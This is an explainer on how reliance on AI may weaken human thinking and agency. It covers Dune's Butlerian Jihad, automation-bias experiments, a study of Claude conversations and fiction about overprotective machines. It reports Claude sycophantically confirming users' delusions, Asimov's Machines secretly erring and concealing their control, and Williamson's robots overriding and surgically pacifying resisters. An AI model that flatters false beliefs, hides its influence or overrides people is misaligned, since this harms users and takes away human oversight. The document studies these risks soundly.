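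*Dune notes* argues that the robot war contradicts Frank Herbert's novels, in which people "turned their thinking over" without being forced. A slogan about not replacing man would be an odd response to machines that were killing him. The preacher in Leto's memory complains of things that "destroy us as humans", which would be a strange way to describe murder. The most elaborate argument concerns Alia, who has her ancestors' memories of the Jihad. She still wishes for a "compliant machine" to replace a human adviser because one could never distrust a machine, which she could hardly believe if she remembered a thousand years of Omnius.

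Together, these arguments are convincing, though some are weaker than others. Alia is losing her mind in the novel where she makes that wish, so her judgment of what is trustworthy is weak evidence. A society under mechanical tyrants might well develop slogans about human dignity as well as survival. But in the passages that *Dune notes* collects, nobody mentions a robot ruler or a robot massacre during the Jihad, and Herbert had many chances to include one.

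Herbert did imagine machines that exterminate people in *God Emperor of Dune*. Siona has a vision of a possible future in which "seeking machines" hunt down the last humans, who cower in burrows and know they cannot escape. Leto believes his long tyranny will prevent this. The vision concerns what might happen thousands of years after the Jihad and doesn't explain why the Jihad took place.

Brian Herbert and Anderson have said they worked partly from notes Frank Herbert left. But their remarks quoted in *Dune notes* are about an unwritten seventh novel and a different set of prequels, so they don't settle whether Frank Herbert would have recognised Omnius.

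Since 2002, the name has covered two stories, one about people who stopped thinking and another about people enslaved by robots. Nobody seems to have measured which one the public has in mind. Recent journalism has often returned to the older story. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* reports that the Reverend Mother's lines about men and machines are circulating again on social media, and says that humanity feared the people who designed and controlled the AI more than the AI itself.

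Popular Science also suggests that Herbert may have meant the Jihad as a clever way to leave AI out of a novel about the far future, so that he could write about power and society, and not as a warning. This is probably partly true, since a far-future story with dukes and duels needs a reason for the absence of computers. But one sentence would have been enough for that, and he was still explaining the revolt in novels he wrote two decades later.

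### The phrase in arguments about AI

People who worry about advanced AI have often wondered why Herbert's society gives up even simple computers. They would understand a ban on machines cleverer than humans, but a pocket calculator seems useful and harmless to them. *Dune notes* answers that machines threaten humanity's existence, even without attacking anyone, when they become "a crutch and a replacement for thinking."

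On this view, the universe keeps changing, and sooner or later something will happen that no existing system was ready for, such as a plague or a war. People who think for themselves may find a new response, but people who depend on machines will have stopped developing, and their machines can only repeat what their makers built into them, so both will fail. By the same reasoning, a crane is harmless because it lifts what no human could, while a computer that plans an economy is harmful even if its plans are good, because the human planners never learn to do better.

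This argument goes further than the usual one about enfeeblement because it treats lost ability as a possible cause of extinction, as Critch and Krueger do. Its weak point is that it assumes machines can't improvise. That was a fair description of the home computers Herbert knew in 1980, but today's AI systems handle many problems nobody prepared them for. If machines can meet a new danger as well as people can, depending on them need not be fatal, though there might be other reasons to object to it. The argument also treats human training as a safeguard, but the Guild's navigators were highly trained, and that didn't protect them.

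Other writers have proposed a real Butlerian Jihad. In his 2021 essay "We Need a Butlerian Jihad Against AI", the neuroscientist Erik Hoel suggested treating AI research as morally repugnant, much as people treat the creation of human-animal hybrids. Such a taboo has an advantage over a safety rule, because people can refuse to build a machine without predicting exactly what it will do. But people disgusted by a machine may not ask which of its uses do harm. Herbert gave his crusaders the same fault, and by Leto's standard it is one more thing people do without thinking. *Without Me You're Nothing* is in effect Herbert's own case against a real jihad, since it blames people's habits and beliefs and would let them keep their computers.

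In April 2026 a man who had called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" was accused of attacking the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, and others condemned the attack. The accused man's writings reportedly concerned the danger that AI would cause human extinction.

That fear differs from the Reverend Mother's, since an AI system could kill a population even if its people were brilliant and independent thinkers. Siona's vision of the hunting machines is the closest thing in Herbert's novels to what the man reportedly feared.

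The name is also a poor fit because Herbert did not present either jihad in his books as a model. In *Dune*, Paul foresees that his followers will fight a jihad across the galaxy, and he spends much of the novel trying to prevent it. The older jihad lasted for generations, and Herbert described it as chaos. Leto, who remembered it, thought it had targeted the attitude behind the machines as much as the machines themselves, and the man with the filing systems still had that attitude ten thousand years later.

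## Accepting a machine's answer without judging it

Herbert never explains how people came to hand their thinking to machines, but psychologists have studied a small, everyday version of it. Automation bias, which Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described in 1996, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A doctor shows it if she removes a harmless growth because the software marked it, or overlooks a growth because the software didn't mark it. She may be able to judge both growths herself, so automation bias is not a loss of skill, but it can cause one because people who stop checking also stop practising.

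### Why people stop checking

A chatbot usually answers a question within seconds, before the person asking has formed a view of her own. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that people start to reason carefully when they notice a conflict or feel unsure, and that a quick, confident answer from an outside source makes this less likely. An accountant who has already estimated a tax bill at £4,000 will check a chatbot's figure of £9,000, but if he hasn't made an estimate, he may just copy it down.

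People also trust fluent language, sometimes more than they should. A person who can write three clear paragraphs about a tax rule has usually learned something about tax. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that chatbots have broken this link between fluency and understanding. Users may treat a chatbot as a trusted expert even though they know it is a computer program. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. This is a proposal, not an experimental result, but users in the 1960s already credited ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, with understanding and empathy.

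Checking takes effort, and since most answers are right, most checks find no errors. People who skip a check save a few minutes and may never find out if the answer was wrong, so they have little reason to start checking again.

### A worked example

Suppose a person working alone would get 70% of some set of questions right, and an AI would get 90% right. (The numbers are invented.) She looks over the AI's answers and corrects the errors she catches, and she never overrules an answer that was right. Out of 1,000 questions, the results are:

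| What the person does | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Works alone | 700 |
| Accepts everything the AI produces | 900 |
| Catches a tenth of the AI's errors | 910 |
| Catches half of the AI's errors | 950 |

If she gradually goes from catching half of the AI's errors to catching a tenth, her score falls from 95% to 91%. This is still far better than the 70% she would manage alone, so using the AI remains sensible even as she loses the ability to catch its mistakes.

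As an AI improves, a person checking its answers catches fewer errors for the same effort. If each check takes a minute and she catches half of the errors, she spends 20 minutes per error caught when the AI is right 90% of the time, and 200 minutes when it is right 99% of the time. Most people would reasonably stop checking at that point, unless the remaining errors were very harmful.

The loss appears on questions the AI is bad at. If it gets only half of them right, the person who catches half of its errors still scores 75%, but the one who catches a tenth scores 55%, which is worse than she would have done alone.

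The example assumes that she never overrules a correct answer, which favors checking. An AI that is right 90% of the time gives nine correct answers for every error, so a person who catches half of the errors gains from checking only if she wrongly overrules fewer than one in 18 of the correct answers. For a person who catches a tenth of the errors, the limit is one in 90. A poor checker may therefore do better to accept every answer, which makes it even harder to tell her that she should keep trying.

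### Experiments on "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, tested how people respond when a chatbot is wrong. They used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. The third experiment, with 450 people online, offered about half of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table shows the share of puzzles people solved:

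| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The last two columns include puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. In the first experiment, they opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer as their own without critically evaluating it. They reserve the term "cognitive offloading" for cases in which the person keeps reasoning and uses the AI as an aid.

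The 79.8% figure is too high as a measure of the harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who "surrendered" would have made the same mistake by themselves. On the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, it lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, although people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If it had no effect when people didn't consult it, then roughly 27 in every 100 consultations turned a right answer into a wrong one, which is still a lot but about a third of the 79.8% figure.

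For the same reason, the experiment can't show that everyone who followed a wrong answer had stopped thinking. A person who worked on the puzzle, reached its tempting wrong answer on her own and then saw the chatbot give the same answer still counts as having surrendered.

People with the chatbot also became more confident. In the first experiment they rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

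In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot, and some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong. When it was right, they did much better than people with no time limit and no chatbot, who solved about 47%.

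Rewards and feedback helped people reject more of the chatbot's wrong answers (42%, up from 20%) and follow slightly more of its correct ones. Shaw and Nave always gave both together, so it isn't clear which of them worked. Even people who received both did much worse with a faulty chatbot than with none (45.5% against 64.2%). Across all the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its errors, while those who enjoyed hard thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

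The first experiment also supports part of the worked example. Averaged across the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be right and those where it was set to be wrong, people with access to it solved about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. Deferring to it helped slightly, even though it was right only half the time, because people so often get these puzzles wrong on their own. The participants were also poor at choosing when to overrule it. If they rejected 7.3% of correct answers and 20.2% of wrong ones from an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 85%, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer. This is only an illustration, since they might well overrule a reliable AI less often.

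Shaw and Nave's experiments, released as a preprint in January 2026, used short puzzles with little at stake. Participants had no warning that someone had tampered with the chatbot, and most people's experience of GPT-4o would have given them some reason to trust it on a puzzle like this. The results show that people accept wrong answers. The enfeeblement argument depends on people accepting more of them over time, which the experiments could not show because each person took part only once.

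### Brain recordings of people writing essays

A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) got much more attention than Shaw and Nave's. For the preprint *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people while they wrote essays. According to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of AI in education, one group wrote with ChatGPT, another with a search engine and a third with no help, over as many as four sessions. The more help people had, the weaker the connectivity between regions of their brains, which is roughly how closely activity in one region tracked activity in another.

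According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own use of AI, the ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written. In the last session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written unaided were given it. The former ChatGPT users remained less engaged. Kosmyna and colleagues called the effect "cognitive debt".

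We would expect lower brain activity in a person who lets a machine compose her sentences, because she is doing less of the work of writing. Her arm muscles would also show little activity while a crane lifted a load for her, and nobody would conclude that the crane had damaged her arm. The difficulty with remembering is more informative, because a writer who can't recall her own argument probably never judged it.

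Only the last session provides evidence about lasting effects, and Oertel and colleagues note that just 18 people took part in it. Those 18 were split between the two directions of the swap, so the evidence that ChatGPT users stayed less engaged comes from a very small group.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue for a more conservative reading of some of Kosmyna and colleagues' results. They object to the small sample and to how the team analysed the brain recordings, and they question whether others could reproduce the analyses. They also point to inconsistencies in the reported results and gaps in the description of the methods. These criticisms don't show that the effect is absent, but they do mean that the study can't support the popular claim that ChatGPT harms the brain.

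### What surveys can and cannot show

Surveys reach people at their real jobs, which laboratory puzzles can't do. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who do knowledge work, such as writing and analysis, about their use of AI tools. The participants gave 936 examples from their jobs. For each one they said whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made this more or less of an effort. (Six of the seven authors work at Microsoft.)

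People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. Participants generally said that critical thinking took less effort with AI, especially if they were confident in it. They also described spending less effort on finding information and producing text, and more on verifying the AI's output and fitting it to the task. Some said they didn't check the output because they were short of time or didn't see it as their job. Others couldn't improve an answer in a field they didn't know.

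Based on the worked example, we would expect sensible people to check an AI's answers less when they trust it more. The survey did not measure how good the AI's answers were, so it can't show whether these people were being sensible. Someone who trusts a reliable tool with a routine email could give the same replies as someone who trusts an unreliable one with a contract.

Self-reports can miss cases where someone accepts an answer without judging it, because she may not notice that she has done so. Lee and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They asked about actions that signal critical thinking, such as checking a source, because people find it hard to observe their own thoughts. A report of "less effort" could also mean either that a person thought less or that the same thinking became easier, as it does when someone uses a spreadsheet to test a budget. The participants chose their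 own examples, and probably left out the ones too routine to remember.

A survey that questions people only once also can't tell causes from effects. *PAUSE* cites a study by Gerlich (2025) of 666 people, in which those who used AI tools more did worse on critical thinking. The link was strongest among younger people. AI may have weakened their thinking, but people who dislike hard thinking may also be quicker to turn to AI, as Shaw and Nave's results suggest. Something else, such as age or job, may also affect both. Gerlich's analysis points to cognitive offloading as what connects AI use to weaker thinking, but because everything was measured at one time, the same figures would fit if weak thinkers offloaded more.

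Researchers could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI for a year and then testing both groups without it. This would be expensive, and many people in the group without AI would probably cheat, as some did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review of how AI affects thoughts, feelings and behaviour, concludes that the cognitive effects of long-term use are still poorly understood.

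### When AI helps people think

Shaw and Nave's first experiment is as much evidence for using AI as against it. A chatbot that gave correct answers raised people's scores by 25 percentage points, while a faulty one lowered them by 14. Since most chatbots are right about most simple questions, their users will often end up with more true beliefs than they would have on their own.

However, a person who copies the correct answer, "5 cents", hasn't reasoned any better and has gained nothing that would help her with the next puzzle. Better evidence comes from studies in which AI comments on people's own work. Lee and colleagues cite early research suggesting that AI feedback can improve the quality and logical structure of people's writing, with the largest gains among weaker students and people less confident in English. These writers had already formed a view before they read the AI's comments,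 so they had something to compare the comments with.

There is some evidence that people accept a machine's answers without judging them. In spring 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers study how people use Claude, its AI model. According to Anthropic (2026), researchers at a Stanford University laboratory found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. When Claude misunderstood a request, correcting it often led people to work out what they wanted. But even people who directed the work varied in how much of the result they understood.

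The same laboratory found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves, but this finding shows that they trust AI with them too.

### Letting a machine decide what matters

The worked example works only for questions with known correct answers. A tax bill has a correct amount, so we can say that the AI is right 90% of the time and that a person gains by deferring to it. We can't say the same about its advice on whether a woman should leave her husband. The right answer depends partly on what she values, and the AI has heard only her side.

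The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats human autonomy, or people's ability to make informed choices and act on them, as a separate area of risk. It describes early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. Most of the studies are short or small, and a test of critical thinking would not show whether people's choices were still their own.

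Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure this in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered if her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition is narrower than the usual sense of disempowerment because it leaves out her influence over society. It also leaves out lost skills, unless she needs them to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values.

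Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. Or she might know it isn't but let the AI persuade her that economic needs come first, although she doesn't really believe it. Or she might keep her abilities and her own view but, for lack of time, send the authorities an AI-written comment that doesn't express that view.

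A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could lead to these outcomes. A small Claude model first filtered out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these rates in its own summary of the study:

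| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes things up | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

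Severe cases are rare, but these rates are averages over all uses of Claude, and about 40% of the conversations involved software development, where the risk was very low. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential. Even at low rates, many conversations could be affected. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs.

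The severe rates are less certain than the table suggests. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every severe case as moderate would pass it. Small errors also matter more when cases are as rare as 1 in 6,000. If the model wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 10,000 as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the cases in the bottom row. The rates could also be too low, since the first filter removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

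### What people asked for and how they rated it

Automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine produces, only partly explains the conversations. When Claude distorted someone's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them. Users who suspected someone was following them, or claimed to be prophets, got replies containing words like "CONFIRMED". They already held these views and were mainly trusting themselves, but Claude's agreement removed a reason to doubt.

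The cases about values and actions come closer to accepting an answer without judging it. People asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, or whether a partner was manipulative, and accepted its verdict. Others asked for the exact words of a message to a lover or relative and apparently sent them unchanged. Sometimes Claude also told them how many hours to wait before sending. Anthropic attributes the problem to "people voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude going along with it.

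Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, a person appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on one, for instance by ending a relationship. In about 1 in 5,600, someone appeared to have acted against their own values. Some who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. These figures are probably too low, because a person who regrets a message has no particular reason to tell the chatbot.

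To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that people had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

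People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and each rating covers a whole conversation rather than the one reply that may have done harm. A person in distress may also have given a thumbs up because Claude was kind to her. Still, the pattern is a problem for any company that judges its chatbot by how satisfied users are at the time, because any regret comes later.

In this sample of rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have come to rely on Claude more or become more willing to confide in it. Or people may have sent in fewer complaints about simple mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, which would make the troubling conversations a larger share of the total.

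Anthropic was studying its own product and used its own models to judge the conversations. Two of the four authors worked there, and the company has an obvious interest in low numbers. But it published some unflattering findings, and the authors released their instructions to the models so that other companies could run the same test. *Who's in Charge?* also passed outside review, since ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists it among its posters for 2026. However, reviewers could not read the conversations, which are private.

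The outside researchers who used Anthropic's data in 2026 faced the same limit. They wrote the questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the totals. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. For now, researchers who want to know how often people accept a machine's judgment without checking it must largely rely on Claude's answers, which they can't check against the conversations.

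## Machines that protect and please people until they stop choosing

People who let a chatbot settle their quarrels can still ignore its advice. The characters in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) lose that option, although their robots are well-meaning and follow their instructions faithfully. Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) and the film *WALL-E* (2008) also show devoted machines and people who decide less and less for themselves, but the machines' instructions and the people's reasons to complain differ from story to story.

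### Three kinds of devoted machine

Williamson's robots, the humanoids, wear their one rule on their name plates: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." Their inventor, Sledge, built them after a war destroyed his planet, and made sure that nobody could interfere with them. They arrive in the small town of Two Rivers offering a free trial. In the version printed in *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947), Underhill, who sells clumsier robots, refuses to sign his business over to them, and a humanoid tells him, "You have no choice, really." One of his salesmen quits because his new humanoid says he needn't work any more. Underhill's wife Aurora is delighted with theirs, which cooks, does her hair and gives their daughter her music lesson. When Underhill orders it out of the house, it stays, because Aurora accepted the trial and only she can end it.

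The humanoids also plan to take over all driving, which they consider too dangerous for people, and they rebuild the Underhills' house with doors that have no knobs, so Underhill has to call a humanoid to get into his own bathroom. In *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing Williamson's robots with Asimov's, Stoddard (2006) lists other bans. Aurora may not cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, or read novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. Anyone who resists gets a brain operation that removes the wish to rebel. Sledge tries to destroy the humanoids, fails, and comes back from his operation content. Underhill then assures his humanoid that he is perfectly happy, because he is afraid of being next. By this point nobody could find out whether people approve of the humanoids, since those who don't must hide it or have surgery.

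The first of Asimov's three laws forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, and the second requires obedience unless it conflicts with the first. Stoddard points out that this is nearly the same as Williamson's rule. He reads the two writers' stories as arguments about government, with Asimov in favour of a planned economy and Williamson against it. Taken literally, Asimov's first law would also stop people from driving. In "The Evitable Conflict", though, the computers that run the world economy, called Machines, apply the law to humanity as a whole, so they can let individuals take risks and can do a few people a little harm for everyone's benefit.

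Small errors begin to appear in the Machines' plans, such as an oversupply of steel and a canal that falls behind schedule. Members of the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful executives who want to make their own decisions, lose money and influence as a result. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, concludes that the Machines make these errors on purpose. They allow for disobedience in their calculations, so an executive who ignores their instructions changes nothing. They don't explain this, because people would be unhappy to learn that humans are no longer in control. Most people, unlike the executives, don't realize how much the Machines control. Calvin isn't troubled. She says humanity was always at the mercy of climate, war, and economic forces it didn't understand.

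Asimov's characters have lost influence but can still do their jobs, while the passengers of the starship *Axiom* in *WALL-E* have lost abilities as well. A corporation called Buy n Large sent their ancestors on a cruise that was planned to last five years but has lasted 700. Robots see to the passengers' every comfort, and hovering chairs carry them about with screens in front of their faces. When they hear an announcement that blue is the new red, they all press a button to change the colour of their clothes. A woman named Mary, whose screen has gone off, looks around and discovers that the ship has a swimming pool, though nobody had kept her away from it. Only the autopilot uses force, and only when the captain tries to return to Earth, which the head of the corporation had secretly forbidden centuries before.

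### Whether doing what people want takes away their choices

Alignment researchers usually try to make an AI system do what its users intend. The stories suggest that this may not be enough. The humanoids follow an instruction, Asimov's Machines pursue humanity's long-term good, and the robots on the *Axiom* give passengers what they want in the moment, but people don't stay in charge of their own lives in any of these stories.

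*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) applies this worry to real systems. It defines agency as having worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and the means to reach them. It claims that a very capable AI system that aims only to satisfy people's intentions will tend to reduce their agency, even if the system is truthful, understands them perfectly and doesn't seek power for itself.

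A machine that tries to please people chooses the action it expects them to approve. People judge what they notice, and they are bad at noticing a loss of control because they can still feel in control after losing it. The machine will therefore rate an action highly if it pleases a person now but leaves her fewer options later. It can also win more approval by changing what people want. Someone with a few predictable wants is easier to satisfy than someone with many, so a machine that influences people's wants will tend to make those wants fewer and more predictable.

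Mitelut and colleagues simulate a person who repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally good in the long run. Random outside influences push the value she places on each option up or down, and over 10,000 steps she keeps choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then add an AI system that recommends whichever option it estimates she values most, and each recommendation makes her value that option slightly more. This effect is only 1/200 as large as the random influences, but one option gradually crowds out the rest.

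Such a small nudge can matter because random pushes largely cancel out. If 10,000 random pushes each move a value up or down by 1, the value typically ends up about 100 from where it started. The same number of nudges of 0.005, all in one direction, add up to 50.

The simulation shows how little influence might be enough, but not that real AI systems have that influence, because Mitelut and colleagues built it in. It is also unclear what the simulated person lost, since her four options were equally good and she collected more reward with the AI than without it. Someone who tries four good restaurants and settles on one is not harmed, as long as the others stay open and she could still enjoy them.

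As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to count agency separately from whatever else they optimise, with a penalty for any goal that becomes less valuable or harder to reach. Suppose a person has four goals worth 10 points each (the numbers are invented). A recommendation that raises one goal to 35 and lowers the others to 3 each increases the total from 40 to 44. Their formula gives less weight to goals that have lost value. If those goals count for half, the total is 39.5, and the recommendation no longer looks like an improvement.

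However, the formula's penalty has no effect when a goal is reduced to zero, because it only lowers whatever is left of a damaged goal. A recommendation that raises one goal to 45 and reduces the other three to zero scores 45 with or without the penalty. Subtracting points for each loss would fix this.

Mitelut and colleagues consider the objection that intentions may already cover agency, since a person who asks for a cure for cancer surely also means "without taking over my life". They reply that agency has to be a separate and primary goal, because most safety methods rely on human judgment, which an AI system can influence. They agree that nobody could calculate the effects of an action on everyone's future options, and suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. They also agree that their proposal would slow AI development, and offer no solution.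 Another objection is that biological needs such as food and company are hard to manipulate. They reply that AI could meet those needs at a bare minimum while people lost control of everything else, which they call "domestication".

Another objection is that giving up control may be a natural bargain, like single cells becoming parts of a body. Mitelut and colleagues ask who would have the right to accept it for everyone, and whether it could ever be safe to hand nearly all agency to a technology with no known limits. Their questions are a good reply to anyone who wants to accept the bargain soon, but they don't answer someone who thinks it would be good if it were safe and people agreed to it.

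They also expect that people won't be able to foresee how a superhuman system's actions will affect their options, and conclude that AI systems must increasingly assess this for them. Oddly, under this proposal people would rely on a machine to protect them from losing control to machines. They would have to trust its view of what was good for them, roughly as everyone does in "The Evitable Conflict".

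### A machine that isn't sure what people want

Stuart Russell, who also warned that people may stop learning what machines already know, proposes a different safeguard in *Human Compatible*. He thinks a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do. It would then have a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off, because someone who tries to do so probably has information that the machine lacks.

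Suppose a robot is thinking of giving Underhill doors without knobs, which would be worth 10 points to him if he likes them and cost him 10 if he doesn't. It can go ahead, or it can ask him and build the doors only if he says yes. The table shows the points it can expect on average, again with invented numbers:

| Chance that he would like the doors | Robot goes ahead | Robot asks, and he always knows what he wants | Robot asks, and he answers wrongly one time in five |
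|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |

When the robot is fairly unsure, it does better to ask Underhill, even if he sometimes gets his own wishes wrong. When it is 90% sure, it should still ask him if he always knows what he wants, but it does better to ignore him if he makes mistakes. This could make enfeeblement worse. People out of practice at deciding for themselves will probably make more mistakes, so the machine will have less reason to ask them, and they will get even less practice.

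Uncertainty about what people want would improve the humanoids. They assume that safety matters more than anything else, so they treat a protest as a symptom. A robot built on Russell's principles would treat Underhill's protest as evidence of what he prefers, and would probably restore his doorknobs. On the *Axiom*, though, hardly anyone protests, and a robot that studied the passengers would correctly conclude that they like their chairs.

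The passengers may like the chairs because they have spent their whole lives in them. Russell recognises that machines can change preferences, and one of his examples is a social media algorithm that gets more clicks by making its users more predictable. A machine meant to satisfy people's preferences therefore needs a rule for which ones count. If it serves the preferences they will have later, it can succeed by giving them preferences that are easy to satisfy. If it sticks to the ones they have at the start, it will still be keeping a man single at 50 because he wanted never to marry when he was 20.

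The machine could instead consider how people want their preferences to change. A woman may be glad that music lessons taught her to like Bach and sorry that an app taught her to look at her phone every ten minutes. But people's opinions about their own preferences can change too, and a passenger who has never left her chair may not have any. Russell's proposal makes a machine less likely to misjudge what people want, but somebody would still have to give it a rule about which changes in their wants it may cause.

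### Catering and caring

Rousse distinguishes catering from caring. He argues that most current AI systems cater, because they give people what they ask for. Drawing on the writer Brian Christian, he says that a carer sometimes acts against what a person wants at the moment. The carer does this to help that person become able to run her own life.

Rousse describes the capacity to care as a set of skills that people have to practise. They need to let unplanned things strike them as important, put vague concerns into words, commit themselves without a guarantee, and make and keep promises to each other. AI can take away chances to practise each of these skills. If a woman feels that something is wrong at work and has a chatbot write her complaint, she may never discover what was bothering her. Rousse thinks dating apps already work against the first skill by offering a preselected menu of people.

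The humanoids also override people's wishes for their own good, so a machine that cares could turn into one of them. Rousse's safeguard is that care should respect people's autonomy and not dominate them. In a 1991 interview, Williamson traced the feeling of the story to his early childhood on a ranch in Mexico, where his mother, terrified of the surroundings, kept him in a crib when he needed to get out and crawl. He said he couldn't hate the people who overprotected him, because he loved them.

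A good parent lets the child out of the crib and steps in less often as he gets steadier. In principle, a company could check whether its chatbot works this way by tracking whether people need less help with the same kind of task over time. However, adults don't usually ask a chatbot to make them more independent, and many just want it to fill in a form. Rousse gives designers questions to ask about a system, but no way to score the answers.

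### Testing whether chatbots support people's choices

The most direct attempt at scoring comes from Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*. They tested how 25 AI models responded to 3,000 invented messages from users, 500 for each of six behaviours that they think support agency. Another AI model read each response and took points off for faults, starting from ten. The scores below are averages for all 25 models:

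| Behaviour | What the user's message contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request with crucial information missing | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A choice between an odd personal value, such as a love of palindromes, and an ordinary benefit, such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A paragraph with one false statement in it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A plea to make a major life decision for the user | 39.2% |
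| Encourage learning | A question from someone who wants guidance without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the chatbot become, say, the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

No company's models did well at everything. Anthropic's had the best scores overall and were the most likely to leave major decisions to the user (59.5%, compared with 17.8% for xAI's). But they scored worst at respecting users' odd values (25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's). When a user begged for a decision, the typical model hesitated but then recommended something.

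Newer models were better in some ways and worse in others. On asking clarifying questions, four recent models scored between 62% and 81%, while 12 older ones scored under 10%. On social boundaries, the Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, but the later Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from mid-2025, and their makers have since released several successors. The scores are therefore a better guide to how much models can differ than to how chatbots behave today.

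The test of learning is easier than it looks, because the user has asked for help without the answer. A model that gives the answer away has therefore also failed to follow a plain request. In one example, the user wants to understand a puzzling statistic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested a small experiment and got full marks, while Claude 3 Haiku explained everything and got no marks. The test leaves out pupils who want the answer, who are the ones teachers worry about. A model that withheld the answer from them would support their learning but go against their wishes.

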